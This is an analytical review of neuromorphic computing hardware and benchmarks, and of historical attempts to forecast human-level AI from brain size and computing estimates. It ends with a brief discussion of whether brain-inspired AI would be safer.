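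The gesture network that Scholze and colleagues ran on SpiNNaker2 was 94.0 percent accurate in the training software and 92.04 percent accurate on the chip. The comparison puts the chip at a slight disadvantage because its memory could hold the spikes from only one second of each gesture, and the gestures last about six seconds on average.

Spiking networks, including TrueNorth's in 2016, have come close to conventional ones on small image tests, but larger models are harder. Shankar and colleagues list combining spikes with foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI products, as one of four critical challenges.

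Some models described as spiking also use few spikes. Oh and Lee measured what passes through the connections of SpikeGPT, a language model with 216 million weights, and found that spikes caused only about 0.003 percent of the synaptic events. The rest carried ordinary numbers, sent at every step, so the hardware had almost no computation to skip.

### Software

*Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a roadmap in *Nature* by Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025), compares the field's software with the tools for conventional AI. Programmers can write a conventional network once and run it on many kinds of hardware. Neuromorphic chips differ in their neuron models and restrictions, so programmers often have to understand each chip in detail and rewrite their algorithms for it. The field has a widely adopted format for exchanging descriptions of individual neurons and connections, but not yet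 one for whole network designs. It also lacks tools for optimising large models and running them across many machines.

SpiNNaker2's software has some of these gaps. It supports only fixed synapses in spiking networks and a limited range of layers in conventional ones. Scholze and colleagues also warn that heavily loaded cores can get out of sync, so running the same network twice may not give exactly the same result, which makes errors harder to find.

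Kudithipudi and colleagues think most users won't switch from their current systems unless the advantages are clear. Better software would make it easier to find out whether there are any, so I would prioritize it over building larger machines.

### One patch of cortex as a common test

The best available comparison of machines uses the standard model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of the brain's surface. The model has about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Ten seconds of its activity contain about 2.5 million spikes and 9.6 billion synaptic events.

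*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collects the published results. Its energy figures are the power drawn at the wall socket divided by the rate of synaptic events, so they include the energy used by communication equipment and are much higher than those for a chip alone.

| Year | Hardware | Speed (real time = 1) | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 0.05 | 4.4 microjoules |
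| 2018 | Ordinary processors, 12 computers | 0.41 | 9.9 microjoules |
| 2018 | Nvidia V100 GPU | 0.54 | 0.47 microjoules |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1 | 0.60 microjoules |
| 2021 | Nvidia Titan RTX GPU | 1.4 | – |
| 2022 | Ordinary processors, 2 computers | 1.9 | 0.48 microjoules |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000, 345 FPGA nodes | 4 | 0.28 microjoules |
| 2023 | Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU | 3.7 | 0.074 microjoules |
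| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGA boards | 20 | 0.048 microjoules |

(Rhodes and colleagues cite 5.9 microjoules for the first SpiNNaker run, not 4.4.)

The neuroAIx cluster still seems to lead on both speed and energy for the full-size model. BrainScaleS is 500 times faster and uses about a quarter of the energy per event, but it has run only the much smaller version. Even neuroAIx uses at least 63,000 times as much energy per event as the brain, according to estimates that Senk and colleagues cite.

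SpiNNaker ran in real time two years before any GPU, although its 130-nanometre process was far older than the GPUs' 12-nanometre one. This is good evidence that an architecture designed for spikes has an advantage. But GPUs became nearly seven times faster and six times more efficient between 2018 and 2023, partly because manufacturers were making better chips for other customers, whereas a neuromorphic group has to pay for each new generation of chips itself.

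GPUs may not keep improving at this rate on such a small network. The model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and one leading program starts four separate calculations on the GPU at each step. Each takes at least 2.5 microseconds to start. That adds up to at least 10 microseconds per step, which would limit the program to about ten times real-time speed, however fast the GPU is. Senk and colleagues think specialised hardware could plausibly reach 100 times real-time speed with newer chips, if communication is fast enough.

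The test has weaknesses because a program passes if its firing statistics match the reference, even if it uses a single weight for each group of neurons and regenerates connections when needed. Senk and colleagues ask researchers to declare these shortcuts, which rule out learning at individual synapses.

The model is also too small to test a machine with a billion neurons, because larger networks have to span more chips. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) rightly argues that the model is a hard case for its size, since larger brain networks are less densely connected. But the 32-area macaque model, for example, still ran well below real time on GPUs.

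The comparison doesn't include SpiNNaker2, Loihi 2 or Darwin3. Capacity isn't an obvious obstacle, because at one byte per weight the synapses would fill about 20 of Hala Point's 1,152 chips. A published run on any of the three would be more informative about these machines than another increase in their neuron counts.

### What a synaptic event really costs

Claims that spiking networks save energy are often based on a simple calculation. Researchers count the additions a network performs and multiply by 0.9 picojoules, the energy one addition uses on a chip made in a 45-nanometre process. Oh and Lee surveyed 17 papers on spiking transformers and language models from 2023 to 2026. Thirteen used this method or a close variant, and none measured energy on neuromorphic hardware.

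The calculation leaves out most of what a chip does. For a spiking transformer called SDT V1, the published estimate was 4.5 millijoules per image. Counting events as a chip would process them gives 8.5 millijoules. Each event also requires reading a weight from memory, which takes about 23 picojoules and raises the total to 185 millijoules. Updating neurons and sending messages raises it to 249 millijoules, and the constant power draw of 164 chips raises it to 353. That is 78 times the published estimate, though uncertainty about Loihi 2 means the true multiple could be anywhere from 38 to 266.

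On the simulated chips, two other transformers needed 30 and 42 times as much energy as their published estimates. SDT V1 also needed more energy than one of the others, although the estimates had suggested it would need less. These results don't prove that conventional networks are more efficient, because Oh and Lee didn't run the same analysis on them.

### Sparse events or dense arithmetic

Supporters of neuromorphic hardware argue that its advantage will grow with scale if most of a network is idle at any moment. Scholze and colleagues point out that some new AI models already work similarly, such as mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks and use only a few for each input. They argue that GPUs handle such irregular work badly. Kudithipudi and colleagues repeat the SpiNNaker2 developers' argument that the dominance of GPUs may have held back other methods.

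The opposing case is that dense arithmetic is extremely cheap. A GPU reads a weight once and uses it for many inputs, while an event-driven chip may read it again for every spike. A rough calculation shows how sparse a network has to be. Scholze and colleagues list the Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer, at 2.68 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, and SpiNNaker2 at up to 2.77 trillion. At about 2.7 trillion, one multiplication and one addition together cost 0.74 picojoules. If a synaptic event costs 23 picojoules, event-driven hardware uses less energy only when

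$$\text{events per connection} < \frac{0.74}{23} \approx 0.03$$

On average, then, a connection can carry a spike for only about 3 percent of the inputs. If the network takes four time steps per image, fewer than 1 percent of the neurons can fire at each step. The fruit fly simulation was within this limit, with about 0.3 percent of its neurons active, but Intel's test on Hala Point exceeded it, with 10 percent active. Hala Point uses less energy per event, which would relax the limit somewhat.

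The calculation assumes that the GPU runs at its advertised peak. With one user and one input at a time, it may reach only a tenth of that, which raises the limit to about 30 percent. This is consistent with the good results of Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 in single-user tests. Nobody has yet shown a comparable advantage for data centres on a large, useful model.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether researchers can train very sparse networks that are as accurate as dense ones. Neither a bigger machine nor theory settles that. Kudithipudi and colleagues, some of whom built SpiNNaker, Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2, acknowledge that neuromorphic computing has no equivalent to the proof that quantum computers could factor large numbers efficiently. They note that this proof helped quantum computing attract billions of dollars, and they think the lack of one has almost certainly reduced investment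 in neuromorphic computing.

### The chip "478 times faster" than a GPU

*Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, July 2026) describes a chip from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title.

The chip reconstructs surfaces, according to the abstract of the underlying paper, *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026). The researchers used it to produce three-dimensional models of the brain's folded surface, which could help surgeons. It doesn't simulate the brain's activity. A neural network calculates how the surface should deform, and the chip advances the shape in small steps. Its memory cells store numbers as electrical conductance, so they can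 do arithmetic where the data is stored.

The researchers combined hardware measurements with simulations to calculate a speed-up of 50 to 478 times over Nvidia's A100. The gain over other specialised chips was 4 to 36 times. These results are impressive for one task and support the idea of computing inside memory. But neither the abstract nor Peking University gives a neuron count or mentions spikes. The abstract also doesn't compare the chip's speed with a brain's, so the results have no bearing on whether a billion-neuron machine would be useful.

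### What the roadmaps expect

In their roadmap, Kudithipudi and colleagues expected systems with more than 10 billion neurons to be available by 2026. SpiNNaker2's makers offer a 10.5-billion-neuron system, but the largest one known to be running is still the one in Dresden, which has about half as many neurons. The roadmap's chart lists the first SpiNNaker machine at 235 million neurons rather than a billion. This figure matches the 256 neurons per core that the machine's software typically used.

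The roadmap doesn't treat size as the main requirement. It compares the breakthrough the field hopes for to AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that persuaded many researchers to take deep learning seriously. AlexNet ran on two GPUs, and much larger systems followed after it worked. Kudithipudi and colleagues suggest that a neuromorphic breakthrough might also start on a small machine. They also ask whether neurons and synapses are the right units for designing these systems.

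*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) has a more ambitious wish list for the next five years, including a neuromorphic copy of a mouse brain based on a complete map of its connections. It cautions that five-year aims may prove too optimistic. At the density of the fruit fly model, simulating a mouse's 71 million neurons would take five or six machines the size of Hala Point. Builders would still need the complete map of connections even if they could use fewer machines.

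## What neuron counts say about when advanced machine intelligence arrives

Several forecasters have used the size of the human brain to predict when machines will be as intelligent as people. Their argument has three premises:

1. To match a person's abilities, a machine needs to be roughly the size of a human brain, measured in neurons or computing power.
2. Hardware improves steadily enough to predict when it will reach that size.
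3. Soon afterwards, researchers will find suitable wiring and weights, or a way for the machine to learn them.

The hardware forecasts have been fairly accurate. AI has also become very capable, but its builders didn't achieve this by copying the brain, which is how some of these forecasters expected it to happen.

### From brain size to a date

De Garis took the argument furthest in *The Artilect War*. He estimated that the human brain processes $10^{16}$ bits a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 10,000 synapses each and 10 bits a second per synapse. He expected computers to store one bit on each atom by about 2020, and thought each atom could switch in a quadrillionth of a second. A hand-held machine would then process $10^{40}$ bits a second, $10^{24}$ times as many as a brain. De Garis called such machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and treated the ratio as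 a measure of their mental capacity.

The same paper contains a good reason not to do that. De Garis noted that the best supercomputers were already close to the brain's processing rate but "far from being intelligent by human standards". He expected neuroscience to supply the missing knowledge. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, he accepted that speed and size don't automatically produce intelligence, but called them prerequisites for it.

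In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec counted computer instructions instead of neurons. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. Moravec estimated that the brain is 100,000 times the size of the retina, so matching it would take $10^{14}$ instructions a second.

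This estimate depends heavily on comparing the retina and the brain by volume. By Moravec's figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, only 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neuron count instead gives $10^{12}$ instructions a second, which the best supercomputers of 1998 already exceeded.

Moravec had a better argument for expecting software to improve once hardware did. From 1960 to 1990, the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions a second, because budgets shrank as computers got cheaper. From 1990 their power doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars. Programs for reading printed letters relied on hand-built rules at first, but learned from examples once computers were ten times faster. This is good evidence that weak hardware had limited AI, though it doesn't show that better hardware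 was enough on its own.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) used Moravec's figure as a lower estimate and $10^{17}$ operations a second as an upper one. He also gave biological reasons to think the wiring would be manageable. When researchers redirected visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. In people who lost their sight early in life, the visual cortex can help with reading Braille. If cortex is general-purpose tissue shaped by experience, a builder needs only a rough starting structure, a few learning rules and plenty of sensory input. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough by 2012.

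Some whales have larger cortices than humans but no comparable language. Bostrom suggested that a simple difference, such as a stronger drive in humans to learn abstract relationships, might explain this. If so, cortex size alone doesn't determine ability.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts. In 1999 he estimated that the brain has 100 trillion connections, each performing 200 calculations a second, for a total of $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations a second, according to Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach that total by about 2020, and machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029.

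### How the forecasts turned out

De Garis made several dated forecasts besides the CAM-Brain target. He announced plans in Times Higher Education for a second machine with a billion neurons, which he elsewhere expected in about four years. According to *The China Brain project and the future of industry* (Wood, 2009), he later predicted that artificial brains would be the world's biggest industry by about 2030, because people would want intelligent robots at home.

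| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| De Garis: CAM-Brain with a billion neurons | 2001 | Capacity reached 75 million |
| De Garis: second machine with a billion neurons | About 2004 | Never built; Starlab went bankrupt in 2001 |
| Bostrom: supercomputer with $10^{14}$ operations a second | 2004 to 2008 | Reached by 2005 |
| Bostrom: enough neuroscience to imitate the brain's basic principles | 2012 | Missed |
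| Modha and Markram: human-scale brain simulation | 2019 | No near-real-time run reported by late 2026 |
| Kurzweil: $1,000 computer with $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations a second | About 2020 | Missed by a factor of about 2,000 |
| De Garis: one bit per atom | About 2020 | No such computer on the market |
| Bostrom: supercomputer with $10^{17}$ operations a second | 2015 to 2024 | Reached by 2020 |
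| Moravec: home computer with $10^{14}$ instructions a second | Before 2030 | Nearly reached by 2022 |
| Kurzweil: human-level machine intelligence | 2029 | Not yet due |
| De Garis: artificial brains as the biggest industry | About 2030 | Not yet due |

The 2005 supercomputer was IBM's Blue Gene/L, and the 2020 one was Japan's Fugaku, which could perform about $4 \times 10^{17}$ operations a second. Carlsmith noted that in 2020 a GPU capable of $10^{14}$ operations a second cost around $10,000. Two years later, a $1,600 graphics card came close to that speed.

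In a 1998 paper, Bostrom made a case for expecting superintelligence (an intellect much smarter than the best humans in practically every field) by about 2033. He never presented this as certain, and in 2008 he put the probability below 50 percent.

### Big enough, but unable to do anything

Brain-sized spiking networks have existed since Izhikevich's run in 2005, and none has come close to general ability.

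Supporters of the forecasting argument can reasonably reply that these tests were unfair. The networks were wired statistically instead of copying a real brain's connections, most couldn't learn, and none had a body or ran in real time. Nobody should expect a randomly connected network to think just because it is large.

But a forecaster who accepts this reply must predict the progress of neuroscience as well as that of chips. Of the four missing things, only speed improves with hardware at a rate that anyone can project, while the wiring and the learning rules depend on discoveries. De Garis eventually took neuroscience into account. In an interview for the profile *Hugo de Garis*, he put "real AI" many decades away because people would first have to scan the brain and analyse the results.

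Bostrom's argument from the flexible cortex avoids some of this problem. If he was right, the missing ingredients were learning and experience, and a random starting network might have been good enough. The large simulations can't show whether he was right, because nobody has run a human-sized spiking network that learned from a lifetime of sensory input.

### Sejnowski and Horgan

Sejnowski and the science writer John Horgan argued about these questions in 2010. In April, Sejnowski wrote in *Scientific American Mind* that reverse-engineering the brain was becoming more plausible. Researchers were mapping wiring and recording from more neurons at once, and computers kept getting faster. He expected the knowledge to lead to devices such as cars that drive better than people and radios that share the airwaves more efficiently.

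Horgan replied in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!* that Modha's and Markram's simulations resembled the plastic brains neuroscientists keep on their desks, because they had the right parts but couldn't do anything. He also compared them to the palm-frond aeroplanes that some Melanesian islanders built after the Second World War, which looked like real ones but couldn't fly.

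Horgan's more serious objection was that counting spikes passing through synapses may be the wrong way to measure the brain's processing. At one spike per synapse per second, the brain performs at least a quadrillion operations a second, and computers were getting close to that. But the brain might also process information inside neurons or across large groups of them. Scientists didn't know how it encoded information, so they couldn't tell which details a model could leave out.

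Horgan and Sejnowski agreed more than Horgan's title suggests. Sejnowski never wrote that an artificial brain was imminent, and thought that a human-scale simulation in 2019 would at best resemble a baby's brain or a psychotic one. Horgan was right that faster computers wouldn't be enough to produce a working copy of the brain, and his scepticism about Markram's ten-year promise has held up. But he treated doubts about brain simulation as reasons to dismiss AI pioneers' broader predictions, even though progress in AI didn't depend on deciphering the neural code.

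### Turning synaptic events into operations

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He estimated how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to match the brain's performance on any task. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as adding two decimal numbers.

His main method begins with synaptic events:

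$$\text{operations per second} = S \times r \times c$$

Here $S$ is the number of synapses in the brain, $r$ is the average number of spikes reaching each synapse per second, and $c$ is the number of operations needed to represent one spike's effect. In the simplest model, each spike takes a single addition, so $c$ is 1. With $10^{14}$ synapses and one spike every ten seconds, the brain needs $10^{13}$ FLOP/s. Other reasonable or once-popular assumptions give much higher totals:

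| Assumptions | Synapses | Spikes per second at each | Operations per spike | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's low values | $10^{14}$ | 0.1 | 1 | $10^{13}$ |
| Carlsmith's high values | $10^{15}$ | 1 | 1 | $10^{15}$ |
| The same, modelling how each spike's effect rises and fades | $10^{15}$ | 1 | 40 | $4 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | $5 \times 10^{14}$ | 100 | 5 | $2.5 \times 10^{17}$ |
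| Kurzweil's upper estimate, 2005 | $10^{14}$ | 200 | 1,000 | $2 \times 10^{19}$ |

(Bostrom rounded the total to $10^{17}$ and counted bits instead of operations.)

The highest total is two million times the lowest. Bostrom assumed that computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, and at that rate hardware would take 21 to 31 years to cover the difference. A forecaster can therefore move the predicted date by decades by choosing a different total, even though the brain and the rate of hardware progress stay the same.

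Bostrom's assumed average of 100 spikes a second is far too high. Carlsmith cites a calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes a second in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body does. Replacing 100 with 1 cuts Bostrom's total to $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ and makes his date seven to ten years earlier.

After considering learning and more complicated neurons, Carlsmith found $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s a plausible range. He thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ would be enough, and saw a less than 10 percent chance that the task needs more than $10^{21}$. He stressed that neuroscientists don't agree on the answer.

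The range is also easy to misuse. Hala Point can process 380 trillion synaptic events a second, which is within Carlsmith's range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ for the whole human brain, but nobody has found a general problem-solving program to run on it. Carlsmith warned that a computer also needs enough memory, fast enough connections and the right software, "which may be very hard to create".

His figure isn't a minimum either. He compared the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying an existing steel bridge. The existing bridge can show that a certain number is enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

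### From running a brain to training one

Creating an AI system takes much more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needed about ten billion operations to classify a picture, but a billion times as many to train. Forecasts based only on the brain's speed leave out the computation needed for training.

His colleague Ajeya Cotra tried to include it in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", which used facts about biology to estimate how much computation training an advanced AI system might take. One anchor was a human lifetime. At $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, a brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations in 32 years. At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that the evolution of humans took around $10^{41}$ operations.

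Cotra spread the probability over several anchors and combined them with forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. This gave an even chance by about 2050 of transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In 2022 Cotra moved that date to about 2040.

The same year, Google trained its language model PaLM with about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, more than this estimate of the computation in a human lifetime. PaLM could do many things, but it could not replace an educated adult. With the methods of 2022, a lifetime's worth of computation was therefore not enough to match one, although better methods could lower the requirement.

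Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, argued in 2021 that forecasts shouldn't start from such anchors. Machines don't have to use computation the way brains or evolution do, so we can't predict their arrival from the amount biology used. This is a strong objection to any single anchor. It is weaker against Cotra's broad range, which allowed for a good deal of uncertainty, but a range from the computation of one lifetime to that of all evolution doesn't narrow the date much by itself.

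### Waiting for a brain scan

Whole brain emulation would copy the brain's wiring rather than guess it. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for emulation at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to Carlsmith, their estimates of the computing power needed ranged from $10^{15}$ FLOP/s to model populations of neurons to $10^{43}$ FLOP/s to model individual molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop, most experts expected the level of detail needed to be between a spiking network, at $10^{18}$ FLOP/s, and a model of the brain's chemistry, at $10^{25}$ FLOP/s.

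*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) updates this work and calls a model an emulation only if it behaves like the brain for the same internal reasons. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary. An emulation of the writer would have the memory or report that it had none.

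An emulation needs a map of the brain's connections and recordings of its activity. Researchers have made far more progress on the maps:

| Animal | Neurons recorded at once | Connections mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About half | Complete, in about ten animals |
| Fruit fly | Tens of thousands | Complete |
| Young zebrafish | About 80 percent of the brain | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished |
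| Mouse | About 1 million, or 1 percent | One cubic millimetre, with 120,000 neurons |
| Human | Very small areas, in clinics | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked |

The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are also larger and harder to trace.

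Imaging is only a small part of this cost. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. People would then have to check the computer's tracing, which would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI methods have cut the cost of checking to about that of imaging, which would make a mouse brain much cheaper to map. A human brain would still produce at least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes) of images.

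Recording may be the harder problem. Researchers can preserve a dead brain and spend years scanning it, but they have to record activity while the animal is alive. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammalian brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose studying worms, flies and fish until researchers can work out a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably, and then applying those methods to larger brains.

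By comparison, the computing looks manageable. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons takes about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One modern GPU is fast enough, and four to seven would have enough memory, though the connections between the GPUs might be too slow. The Allen Institute thinks emulation of a human brain is probably a few decades away. Advanced AI would not have arrived yet if it had depended on copying the brain, as de Garis came to believe it did.

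### Trained networks got there first

The most capable AI systems of late 2026 are large networks that companies train on GPUs and similar chips. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of software into another programming language in 11 days.

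Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promotes its models by neuron count. Their networks borrow the general idea of weighted connections from the brain, but *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) calls modern AI architectures fundamentally different from brains.

Bostrom correctly expected machines to learn from large amounts of experience once the hardware was good enough. But he thought backpropagation, the standard way to train a network by tracing its errors backwards, worked well only up to a few thousand neurons, so he looked to neuroscience for learning rules that would scale better. Companies now use backpropagation to train networks with hundreds of billions of weights.

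Moravec's forecast looks best in hindsight. He expected efficient programs that learned from examples, rather than copies of individual neurons, to become much more capable as computing got cheaper. His dates have also held up well so far. But by his own figures, his brain estimate could have been 100 times lower, so the match in timing is partly luck.

None of this proves that a machine with less computing power than a brain can match people. The data centres that train and run leading models far exceed Carlsmith's $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, so human-level ability may well require computing on that scale. But the companies that use these data centres reached that scale without simulating brain-like neurons, and IBM's 2012 simulation of such neurons did not produce human-level ability.

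### What neuromorphic hardware could still change

Neuromorphic machines could make AI cheaper to run. Carlsmith's range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ synaptic events a second would take between 50 watts and 5 kilowatts at Darwin3's rate of about 5 picojoules per event, not counting the energy used for communication. The low end is not far above the brain's 20 watts. To benefit, developers would need a sparse network as capable as today's dense ones, and nobody has trained one. Since capable AI already exists, lower running costs would mostly affect how widely people use it.

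Robots are a more natural use for neuromorphic hardware, since small chips already handle one input at a time well. De Garis's household robots may eventually contain neuromorphic parts, but those parts could handle vision or balance with far fewer than a billion neurons.

Large machines are most clearly useful for emulation, where researchers want to study the neurons themselves. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the connections between chips as the main hardware limits on emulating mammalian brains, and their estimate for a mouse allows 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron. At that rate, Hala Point's 18 gigabytes of synaptic memory would hold about 0.6 million to 1.2 million neurons, less than 2 percent of a mouse brain. The SpiNNaker2 machine in Dresden has 69 terabytes, enough for more than 2 billion neurons. Nearly all of that is external memory, which its software for spiking networks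 can't yet use, so fixing the software would do more for emulation than adding racks.

### Is brain-inspired AI safer?

De Garis expected a war late this century between people who want to build artilects and people who fear them, and he thought it would kill billions. He got the number by extending a graph of deaths in past wars, which is no basis for a forecast. A better argument, which he includes in his account of the opponents' case, is that engineers can't predict what a machine will do if they evolve it to be too complex to understand. De Garis planned to build CAM-Brain by evolving it in this way.

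Bostrom wrote in 1998 that people would probably create superintelligence even without a guarantee that it would be harmless, because the economic and military incentives were so strong. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he wrote that a faithful emulation of a person would at least begin with human motives. Neuromorphic AI, as he used the term, would combine some of the brain's mechanisms with other methods, and its builders might get it working without understanding it or giving it human values. Bostrom worried that emulation research would lead to neuromorphic AI first, and thought it might be especially unsafe.

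Some people hope that AI with a brain-like architecture could be easier to align with human values, a view Zanichelli and colleagues mention. There is little reason to believe this of the machines built so far. Using leaky integrate-and-fire neurons does not in itself give a network human values, which would have to come from its wiring and training.

A better reply to Bostrom is that conventional AI turned out to be hard to understand too. Carlsmith notes that trained networks are difficult to interpret even though researchers can inspect every weight. He also describes an experiment in which the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used their field's methods to study a simulated microprocessor. They could observe and change any part of it, but the methods didn't give them a meaningful account of how it processed information. Bostrom's worry about poorly understood machines therefore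 applies to the AI that companies already sell, which is currently far more capable than neuromorphic machines.

A machine that learns on the chip changes its weights while it works, so it may not behave as it did in testing. The largest published applications on Loihi 2 use fixed weights, so developers still have time to work out how to test systems that keep learning.
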